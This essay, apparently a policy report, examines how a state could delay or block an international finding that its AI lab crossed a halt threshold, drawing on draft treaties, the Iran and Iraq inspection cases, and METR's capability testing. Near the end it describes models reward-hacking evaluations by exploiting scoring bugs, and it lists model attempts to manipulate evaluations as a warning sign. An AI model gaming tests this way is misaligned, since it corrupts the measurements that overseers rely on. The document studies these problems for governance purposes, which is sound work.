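# How states could stall or veto an international finding that their AI developers crossed a halt threshold

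## What a halt finding is and where it can be held up

In a conditional halt, states agree in advance to stop certain kinds of AI development once a system passes a stated line, called the halt threshold. The threshold may be a level of ability, such as being able to carry out AI research without human help, or something easier to measure that tends to rise with ability, such as the amount of computation used in training. A finding is an authorized body's formal conclusion that a country's developers have crossed the threshold, and that country is called the state under review. The state under review has reason to want the finding delayed, weakened or blocked, because a halt would idle some of its most valuable companies, perhaps while rivals abroad catch up.

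No agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026. The description of the mechanics below therefore relies on draft agreements and reasoning from them, while the explanation of why governments hesitate once they have the facts comes from Cold War arms control.

### From test to halt

A model "crossing the line" may mean any of four events, and an agreement can put different people in charge of each.

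- A test result is a measurement. A model attempted certain tasks under certain conditions and got a certain score. It has no legal force by itself.
- A finding is the formal conclusion, by a body with the authority to reach it, that a state's developers have crossed the halt threshold.
- A halt decision is the order to stop development because of the finding. An agreement can make the order automatic, in which case all the political pressure lands on the finding, or leave it to a vote.
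- Enforcement is whatever makes the order true in the data center: the government's instruction to the company, inspections to confirm that the training has stopped, penalties if it has not.

In an invented case, thirty states, including one called Arden, have agreed to stop frontier training when any model can complete at least 50 of 100 set machine learning research projects with no human help. A technical body with an international staff examines systems, inspects sites and reports results. The member states then vote on the consequences in a political council. A lab in Arden has just finished a new model.

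The testers first need access to the model, and they can do very little without Arden's cooperation because the model sits on servers under Arden's law. Arden can delay visas and security clearances, insist that the testers work through an interface the lab controls, or offer them last month's version of the model. It can also dispute elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model with good software tools and a day to spend on each project will usually outscore the same model answering immediately without tools, so whoever sets those conditions influences the score.

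Suppose the testers get in and the model completes 57 of the hundred projects. Someone must then decide whether that score legally counts as crossing the halt threshold of 50. If the projects are a sample of all those the testers might have set, the standard error of the score is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 47 to 67, which includes the threshold. The result is enough for a finding if the agreement uses the raw score, but if it requires 95% confidence, the testers must write more projects and start again. Arden can also argue that some of the projects had leaked into the model's training data, so that the score reflects memory, or that the graders were lenient. Any of these objections might be correct, but a government would also raise them if it were stalling, that is, using procedure, evidence disputes or non-cooperation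 to postpone the outcome whatever the merits of its case.

Once there is a finding, it goes to the political council, where Arden no longer has to argue about machine learning. It can lobby friendly members, ask for a postponement, or try to narrow the order so that it covers only the next training run and not the lab's in-house use of the present model for research. If the rules require consensus, Arden can block the decision by voting no. One member's power to block a decision alone is a veto, whether the text grants it by name or it follows from a consensus rule.

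Even if the council orders a halt, it has no police in Arden to enforce it. Arden's own government has to instruct the lab to stop, possibly over the lab's objections in court, and the technical body has to get back into the data centers to check that it has stopped. A reluctant government can issue a vague instruction, admit the inspectors late, or leave the agreement.

These openings differ in how visible they are. A slow visa attracts little attention, whereas a vote against a halt, cast after the technical staff have reported, is on the record under Arden's name. A state that wants time would probably spend most of its effort early, but no such regime exists, so there is no case to check this against. The value of the time depends on the interim rule, which determines what the lab may do until the dispute ends. If training may continue, each week of argument gives the lab another week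 of development, but if it must stop, delay harms Arden itself.

### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Arden's line was a capability threshold, which has the great advantage of measuring what people are worried about. But a capability test needs a model to test, so by the time there is a score, anyone with access could copy the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Drafters can allow for this by setting the halt threshold well below the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. This safety margin has to cover measurement error and any progress the developer makes while officials argue.

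A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Engineers can estimate the total before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on) and by six. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

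*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and the harm from setting it too high would be enormous. An agreement that waited for evidence of a dangerous ability would have to let developers train the model first.

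Their case also rests on inspectors being able to check compute. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which governments can look for. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. At half its rated speed in 8-bit precision, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a hidden cluster of sixteen would need around two years to reach 10^24 operations. Ten thousand such chips would get there in little more than a day, so unless approval and monitoring come before the run, even a very prompt finding would concern a model that already exists.

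The line is also already behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about four and five times their limit in training compute. Their draft is thus closer to an immediate stop that still permits training below the limit than to a halt that waits for some future discovery. As they acknowledge, 10^24 FLOP will also produce a more capable model as algorithms and data improve, potentially a much more capable one by the time any agreement took effect. They would let the parties revise the thresholds and would restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification.

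If the halt threshold is based on compute, a state under review can't contest a finding by arguing about elicitation, leaked test questions or lenient graders. It can still dispute whether a run happened, how many chips it used and how long it lasted, which gives it a reason to withhold access to buildings and records. The research restrictions bring back disputes of judgment. Inspectors would monitor compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, and two honest experts could easily disagree over whether a given piece of work moves toward superintelligence.

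### Who proposes what

In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join to hold off superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. A technical body coordinates restrictions and verification, and each of the two powers may also verify the other's compliance by its own means. The two are the initial members of the Executive Council that governs the arrangement, so each would start with half the seats. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they concede that the political will is missing.

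*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) proposes a compute threshold that triggers strict oversight rather than an automatic halt. Developers that cross it would face audits of their models, information security and company governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. A state under review would contest that judgment, perhaps through its own national institute if that institute sat in the network.

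In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants rival powers to negotiate when to slow AI development, not how fast it should move in general. They would agree on warning signs, including a rapid rise in the share of AI research done autonomously by AI, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance rational. This design has the advantage of acting earlier than Arden's treaty would, but its triggers are vague. Unless "unusual"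 and "faster than safeguards" were defined numerically, states could stall by disputing whether either condition had been met.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development rather than halt it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would give embedded outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei also wants legislation with speed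 limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Any halt would bind Amodei's own company. Wagman thinks it fair to ask whether the labs' calls for a slower race also serve their competitive interests, though it has become harder to use that question to dismiss those calls. Amodei's outline of international coordination would not give any foreign or joint body the power to order an American lab to stop.

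### What exists in December 2026

Governments have agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House promised the next exchange by November, and the Chinese State Council promised it in November. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also lists the dialogue and the communication channel.

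The incident channel is the closest thing to a way one government might tell another that a model had crossed some threshold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported less willingness to cooperate. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That understanding does not cover AI development. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military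 AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

In the United States, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor should assess it again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. None of the four layers sets a capability level at which training stops.

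The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, places it within a continuing American policy of self-regulation. In early December the companies accepted their first deadlines. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Such auditors might one day produce the test results that a halt regime would need. At present they would report to a company's board, and no international body is ready to receive a finding.

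### After detection

Building such a body would still leave a problem that Fred Iklé, an American strategist, described during the debate over a nuclear test ban. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection does not deter a potential violator who expects to gain more from cheating than the consequences will cost. In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, he criticized the public debate because experts were putting great effort into catching violations and much less into what governments would do next. A state that thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the response has little to fear from even an excellent inspection system.

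Iklé went on to ask why the response might never come. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reconstructs the reasons. The injured government may be pursuing larger policies that it does not want to endanger over a past violation. The world public forgets quickly. International organizations can help sustain the will to punish, but the violator can also exploit their weaknesses. Iklé also doubted that political and economic sanctions would work without military ones, which have problems of their own. A merely restorative response, which brings back the situation before the treaty, leaves the cheater no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response deters better, but the governments that impose it must pay more for defense and risk a sharper arms race.

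The argument carries over to AI with some changes. Iklé was writing about cheats, whereas a halt finding may concern a lab that broke no rule and whose model turned out more capable than anyone expected. The violation begins only if the work continues after the halt decision. Other governments may find it harder still to penalize a state that has so far done nothing wrong. Restoration also looks worse than it did for nuclear tests. If Arden ignores the halt and the other members respond by restarting their own frontier training, Arden keeps whatever lead it has gained and the world loses the agreement.

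Roberts also gives some counterevidence. The United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures since 1961, many states had complied with theirs, and treaties had acquired standing bodies to deal with disputes. Roberts also cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. Later events weakened that example when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a later study that takes up Iklé's question, covers North Korea as one of four cases, along with Versailles, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and Iraq.

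Iklé had insisted that evidence of a violation must strike the public as authoritative and impartial. Roberts found that this had become harder to achieve. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many of those allies came to distrust American evidence in general. Roberts adds that some governments must also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to support penalties. In the Arden case, such governments could easily dispute a score of 57 with an interval that reaches down to 47.

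## Procedural delay and how it differs from legitimate challenge

Procedural delay is stalling by means that the agreement allows. Arden, the invented state whose lab's model scored 57 against a halt threshold of 50, could ask questions, answer slowly and request meetings, holding up the finding for a long time without breaking a rule. In a legitimate challenge, a state takes the same steps because it believes the finding is wrong. Only the motive differs, and the other members can't observe it, so they have to judge Arden by its conduct.

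### Forms of delay

The AI examples here come from reasoning about how a halt regime would work.

Arden would probably begin with requests for clarification. Which version of the model did the testers use? How many attempts did it get at each project? What did the testers count as human help? These are fair questions that a careful lab would want answered. But Arden can also use them to delay the process by asking them one at a time and waiting for each answer before raising the next.

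Jurisdiction is easy to dispute in AI. If Arden's lab trained the model in a neighboring country's data center, on chips owned by a cloud company from a third country, Arden can argue that the finding names the wrong government. It can also claim that the model is a defense ministry project outside the agreement, or that the agreement covers only publicly released models. Tribunals often settle jurisdiction before they consider the merits. If the political council did the same, it might not discuss the score of 57 for months.

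The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would give Arden a say over individual inspectors. In a challenge inspection, which one state requests at a suspected site in another, both states must approve the team. The technical body keeps lists of people whom states have already approved, which should prevent most disputes if the lists are long enough. They may not be, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of those have worked for one of the competing labs. Arden could therefore nearly always object that an inspector has a conflict of interest, and the conflict would often be real.

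A state can stall even more simply by replying late and incompletely. Arden hands over the training logs on the last permitted day but leaves out those for the final two weeks of the run. The technical body then has to write back for the missing logs, which starts another round of requests and replies.

Once the matter reaches the council, Arden can ask it to postpone the vote until the next regular session, or until the testers have repeated their work. Alternatively, the day before the vote, its foreign minister can offer to pause the lab's next training run and admit permanent observers if the council's text contains no formal finding. This offer is harder to turn down than a plain request for more time because the members would get something of value. Iran successfully made an offer of this kind in 2003.

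### Where the deadlines stop

Drafters can counter some of these tactics with deadlines. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a request for clarification must answer within 10 days. Scher and colleagues adapted that procedure for Article XI of their draft, which requires the accused state to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify it within 5 days. They chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

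| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the concern | No separate deadline | 36 hours |
| Give a first clarification | 10 days | 5 days |
| Give further clarification, or complete an expert review | No deadline | No deadline |
| Decide whether a violation occurred | No deadline | No deadline |
| Take an unresolved case to all members | After 60 days, or sooner if urgent | No such step in Article XI |
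| Approve or block a challenge inspection | 12 hours to block, by a three-quarters vote | Approval by consensus, no deadline |
| Admit the inspectors | At least 12 hours' notice before they reach the country | Site access within 24 hours of the council's call |

When a state makes a request through the convention's Executive Council, the first answer can take 12 days: one to forward the question, ten to answer it and one to forward the reply. If the complaining state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the council may have experts examine the evidence. Neither step has its own deadline. After 60 days without a resolution, however, the complaining state may request a special session of all the members. They don't have to decide anything there, but the accused state can no longer keep the matter within a smaller group.

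Article XI of the AI draft has no backstop of this kind. Its two deadlines cover only the first exchange between the governments. The second paragraph lets the complaining state ask the draft's Executive Council for help, and the council may have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The third paragraph lets the council determine that there was a violation and respond, for instance by requiring more monitoring or calling for sanctions. Neither paragraph sets a deadline. Arden could meet both early deadlines with an answer that settled nothing, and it would then face no further deadlines.

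That gap undermines the deadlines' purpose. Scher and colleagues hope disputes will be resolved quickly enough for governments to wait for a ruling before taking "Protective Actions", which the next article of their proposed agreement allows against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and a rival has more reason to act alone if nobody knows when the ruling will come. Arden's delay might therefore provoke a strike as well as give its lab more time.

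An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has two time limits that drafters could adapt. In the first, the council seeks consensus on a technical change for 24 hours and then decides by majority vote. In the second, a state that reports a planned training run of moderate size may treat the agency's silence after 30 days as approval. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, though states may appeal against excessive delay. The 30-day rule gives developers some protection from slow officials, but neither version's dispute article has the opposite rule, under which a finding would take effect if the state under review had not answered it by a set day.

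### Iran and the IAEA, 2002–2006

Arms control history shows how long a finding can take when the rules set no deadline for it. Iran belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check such declarations. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department until 2005, lists the steps that follow a breach. The inspectors, a technical body, report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a political council of 35 member states. The board makes a formal finding of non-compliance, calls on the state to remedy it, and reports the matter to the UN Security Council.

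On August 14, 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Natanz was a plant for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, if run for longer, for bombs. In June 2003 the IAEA asked Iran not to put nuclear material into its trial centrifuges, but Iran went ahead, as UN News' *UN atomic watchdog gives Iran until 31 October* (2003) reported.

The IAEA board set its first deadline on September 12, 2003. Its resolution gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures and cooperate fully, and called on it to suspend enrichment (IAEA, 2003). Although the resolution named no consequence for missing the date, Iran's delegation walked out. Iran had repeatedly warned that it would not accept a deadline that might lead to the Security Council, according to Arab News' *Iran Given UN Deadline Over Nuke Program* (2003). In *Statement by Amb.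 Ali A. Salehi, Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran's ambassador accused some members of wanting "an express ticket to the Security Council" and praised those who would let the agency's process run its course. The United States said it expected the board to reach "definitive conclusions" in November, according to its statement in Scoop's *IAEA Gives Iran One Last Chance to Disclose Nukes* (2003).

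Iran made its offer on October 21, ten days before the deadline. In Tehran, it told the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend all enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel). It also offered to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights, before ratifying it.

On November 10 the director general reported in detail on Iran's breaches, which included enriching uranium and separating plutonium at undeclared facilities. The United States pressed for a finding. Iran replied that a strongly worded resolution would contradict the Tehran agreement, and hinted again that it might leave the NPT. According to Persbo (2003), the three European governments did not want to endanger the agreement they had just negotiated and said they would oppose a finding. PBS (2003) reported that Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister,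 argued for keeping the case inside the IAEA as long as Iran complied in full.

The board gave way to the Europeans on November 26. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the board "strongly deplores" the breaches, welcomes the suspension and makes no finding of non-compliance. It would meet immediately to consider all its options if further serious failures came to light. Both sides declared victory. The American ambassador said that the board had acknowledged Iran's non-compliance, and an Iranian spokesman said that it had proved Iran's truthfulness (PBS, 2003).

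Iran signed the Additional Protocol on December 18, 2003 but did not ratify it. The board adopted four more resolutions in 2004. On November 14, Iran notified the agency of a renewed suspension, which it called voluntary and not legally binding. In August 2005 it restarted the plant at Isfahan that turns uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need. On August 11 the board called on Iran to return to full suspension, but it did not.

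The IAEA's board finally voted on September 24, 2005, by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions that reportedly included Russia and China. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) found that the breaches detailed in the director general's report of November 10, 2003, constituted non-compliance. The board had therefore had the grounds for its finding for 684 days. Even then, it left open when it would tell the Security Council. Four days later, the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) attacked the vote as lacking international consensus and resulting from pressure by certain powers.

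In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals at Natanz and resumed enrichment work. On February 4, 133 days after the finding and just under three and a half years after the disclosure, the board had the director general send the Iran reports and resolutions to the Security Council. Annan (2006), as UN secretary-general, forwarded the director general's letter. The UN imposed sanctions that December, lifted them under a nuclear deal, and reimposed them in 2025.

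Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's negotiators until August 2005, supplied the best evidence that all this was obstruction. His speech, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (2005), later became public. In passages quoted in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*, he says that Iran agreed to suspend work only where it had no technical problems, and that it finished the Isfahan plant while the talks were creating "a calm environment". He says of further negotiations with the Europeans, "At least we would put off going to the U.N. Security Council." Rouhani may have exaggerated for his audience, since a negotiator whose critics at home think he conceded too much has good reason to make a concession sound like a trick. But Iran did finish the plant, and restarted it once it no longer wanted the suspension.

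There is a reasonable case for the board's delay in reporting Iran. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, calls the November 2003 decision not to report a conscious political choice in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. Almost every board member was content with it, because it supported an agreement under which Iran would stop enriching. *Decision Time on Iran* (Goldschmidt 2005) gives a similar account, in which the board in effect held off reporting Iran in return for the suspension. Jenkins adds that the IAEA's statute sets no deadline for reporting a case, and he thinks governments should keep that freedom to leave room for diplomacy. In every other case, the board had reported within days of the finding.

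New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* calls the argument based on the lack of a deadline very poor, partly because the diplomats who used it seemed to want to prevent a report altogether. In 2009, an international commission on nuclear disarmament complained of a delay of nearly three years and wanted the IAEA to stick to technical judgments and leave politics to the Security Council. Jenkins answers that the board acted less than two years after November 2003, and that technical staff would not necessarily have been quicker. The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, openly opposed the vote in September 2005, and Jenkins thinks Iran would most likely have escaped a finding if the decision had been his.

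The two readings are compatible. Iran wanted time, and the board gave it time in exchange for a suspension that did limit enrichment while it lasted. The board also kept the finding in reserve and used it when the bargain broke down. Its mistake, if it made one, was to accept a suspension that left Iran free to finish the plant it would need next. Arden could make the same kind of offer by pausing a training run for which it did not yet have the chips, while builders completed the data center. To get a useful pause, a council would have to find out which part of the work was limiting the lab's progress and make sure the pause covered that part.

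### Iraq, 2002–2003

Iraq is evidence against concluding from Iran that councils should never wait. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspections resumed on November 27 after a four-year gap. The United States and Britain maintained that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and had revived its nuclear program. On March 7, Blix (2003), the chief inspector for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Council in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that resolving the main remaining questions "would not take years, nor weeks, but months."

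Iraq's conduct up to then supported both sides' arguments. The inspectors had prompt access and could carry out professional inspections anywhere without notice. Iraq had tried to attach conditions to the use of helicopters and surveillance planes, then dropped them. Iraq had found few new documents. The inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix would not call the cooperation "immediate" because it had increased only at the end of January. According to a United Nations summary of the meeting, some members insisted that Iraq was cooperating only because it faced an imminent attack, and Blix also attributed the cooperation partly to outside pressure.

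Iraq's dispute over its Al Samoud 2 missiles shows what a legitimate challenge can look like even when the state loses. Iraq argued that the missiles stayed within the range the Council allowed, but an international panel of experts calculated that they did not. Iraq accepted the result and began destroying the missiles, 34 of them by March 7.

Other questions were harder to settle, because a state can be telling the truth and still lack the records to prove it. Iraq said that it had destroyed its old biological and chemical weapons in 1991, and it was now digging up a disposal site to prove it. The inspectors might be able to count the bombs there, but they would still have to establish how many Iraq had made. Blix raised much the same problem with a proposal to measure the anthrax that Iraq had dumped at another site.

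PBS (2003) reported that ElBaradei, whose agency was handling the nuclear side, expected to give the Council a thorough assessment "in the near future". The UN withdrew its staff on March 18, before either he or Blix could finish. Blix recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that the Council received the inspectors' draft work program on March 19 and took no decision on it. The war began the same day. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear program. Iraq had broken the missile limit, but the governments that refused to wait a few more months had gone to war over the main accusation, which was wrong.

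Iraq had obstructed inspectors for much of the 1990s, so its critics had good reason to expect further obstruction. But in March 2003 the inspectors also asked for more time, and they had nothing to gain from protecting Iraq. In the Iranian case, the pressure to wait came from Iran and from three governments with a deal to defend.

### Telling the two apart

These two arms control cases suggest three things that outsiders could check when a state under review objects to a halt finding. Two cases are not enough to prove that these checks would work for AI.

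The first is whether the objector names evidence that would settle the objection. A panel could assess Iraq's claim about its missiles because everyone knew what to calculate. The inspectors had also listed unresolved issues, with steps Iraq could take to resolve each one. Salehi asked to let the process run its course but named nothing that would complete it. If Arden says only that the science of AI testing is immature, the technical body has nothing to recount. If Arden says instead that three of the hundred projects leaked into the model's training data, the body can remove them and count again. Even if the model had completed all three, it would still have 54 out of 97, or about 56%.

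Continued access is a second, weaker sign of a legitimate challenge. Iraq was largely providing it by March 2003, except for interviews. But a state can allow a good deal of inspection and still stall, as Iran did for years. The director general reported good progress there in September 2005, although the board still had to ask for access to individuals, purchasing records and some military workshops. A sudden loss of access during a dispute is more telling, but it may also have an honest explanation, such as military secrets on the same servers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect sensitive sites, but a state that offers less than full access must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts. Arden might, for example, let the testers work inside its own building on an isolated copy of the model, provided it was the current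 model.

Of the three signs of a legitimate challenge, accepting an end date is probably the hardest to fake. Iran rejected in advance any deadline that might lead to the Security Council. According to the director general, it later took the specific steps that the board had demanded by the end of October 2003, but the deadline passed without a decision on non-compliance, and the board set no firm date for making one. A halt agreement could provide that a finding takes effect on the thirtieth day after an objection unless the technical body withdraws the finding. The exact number of days matters less than what happens when they run out. Under this rule, Arden would want to submit its best evidence early, since silence and partial answers would count against it.

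A fixed deadline can also be unfair, because some honest questions take months to answer. The Iraqi case suggests that only the technical body should have the power to extend it. The body would have to name the work still to be done, and Arden could ask for an extension but not grant itself one. ElBaradei's opposition to the 2005 vote suggests that the head of such a body may have political aims too, so the agreement would also need to limit extensions.

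Drafters could deal with bad-faith objections by adapting a rule that the convention applies to accusers. The convention's council can stop a challenge inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors. If an accuser abused the procedure, the council must consider whether to make it bear some of the cost. Article IX has no similar penalty for an accused state that files empty objections. In a halt agreement, the council could dismiss such an objection by the same majority, without Arden or its accuser taking part, while the testers continued their work.

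## Demands for re-testing

Arden could also follow every procedure but say that its model's score of 57 is wrong and ask the technical body to rerun the test. Scientists routinely repeat surprising measurements, so the request is hard to refuse. It may also be justified, because published AI measurements show that scores change when competent people repeat the work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

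METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs the best-known capability test. The test measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon indicates task difficulty rather than the model's speed, so a model with a two-hour horizon can finish a two-hour task in less time, typically several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the five-step procedure.

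1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. Where there is no reliable human time, METR relies on expert estimates or on times from its quality checks.
2. Staff carry out elicitation on a small development set. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it, and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability.
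3. The model attempts each task in a separate, larger test set six times, up to a limit on time and on tokens. This comes to about 1,000 runs.
4. Software flags runs that may contain reward hacks, in which the model gets the score without doing the task. Human reviewers decide what to do with them. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens.
5. An analyst fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

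The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The evaluation runs should take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. A state that was granted five re-tests in a row would therefore gain at least five to ten weeks, even if nobody delayed on purpose.

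### What honest testers can dispute

Elicitation affects the score even when both teams mean well. When METR moved from its own testing software to a system built by the UK AI Security Institute, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 on the same tasks. The older software had evidently elicited slightly better performance from GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, although the uncertainty range covered both figures. On a later set of tasks, the two systems gave nearly identical results for all three models compared.

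The choice of tasks made more difference. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If the halt threshold had been three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it without any change to the model, though both confidence intervals included three hours, so a careful body would have made no finding either time. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

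The human times are uncertain as well. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more in the new suite. The re-analysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 48 hours could then stand for anything from 21 to 110 hours. The estimated rate of growth barely changed, but a halt threshold depends on the level of the horizon.

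Equal steps in hours also do not mean equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

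The token budget has no natural size. Arden could object that the testers let the model spend more on each project than any customer would pay, and its accuser could reply that a government with a data center would spend far more. Both arguments would have some merit, so the agreement has to fix a budget in advance, and that budget will need updating as tokens get cheaper.

Cheating by the model can also make the score uncertain. Suppose reviewers suspect that nine of the 57 successful runs in Arden exploited a scoring bug. If they count all nine as failures, the score drops to 48 and there is no finding. If they are sure about only five and count those as failures, the score is 52. Excluding the doubtful runs would give another figure. A model that cheated on a project might also have been able to complete it without cheating.

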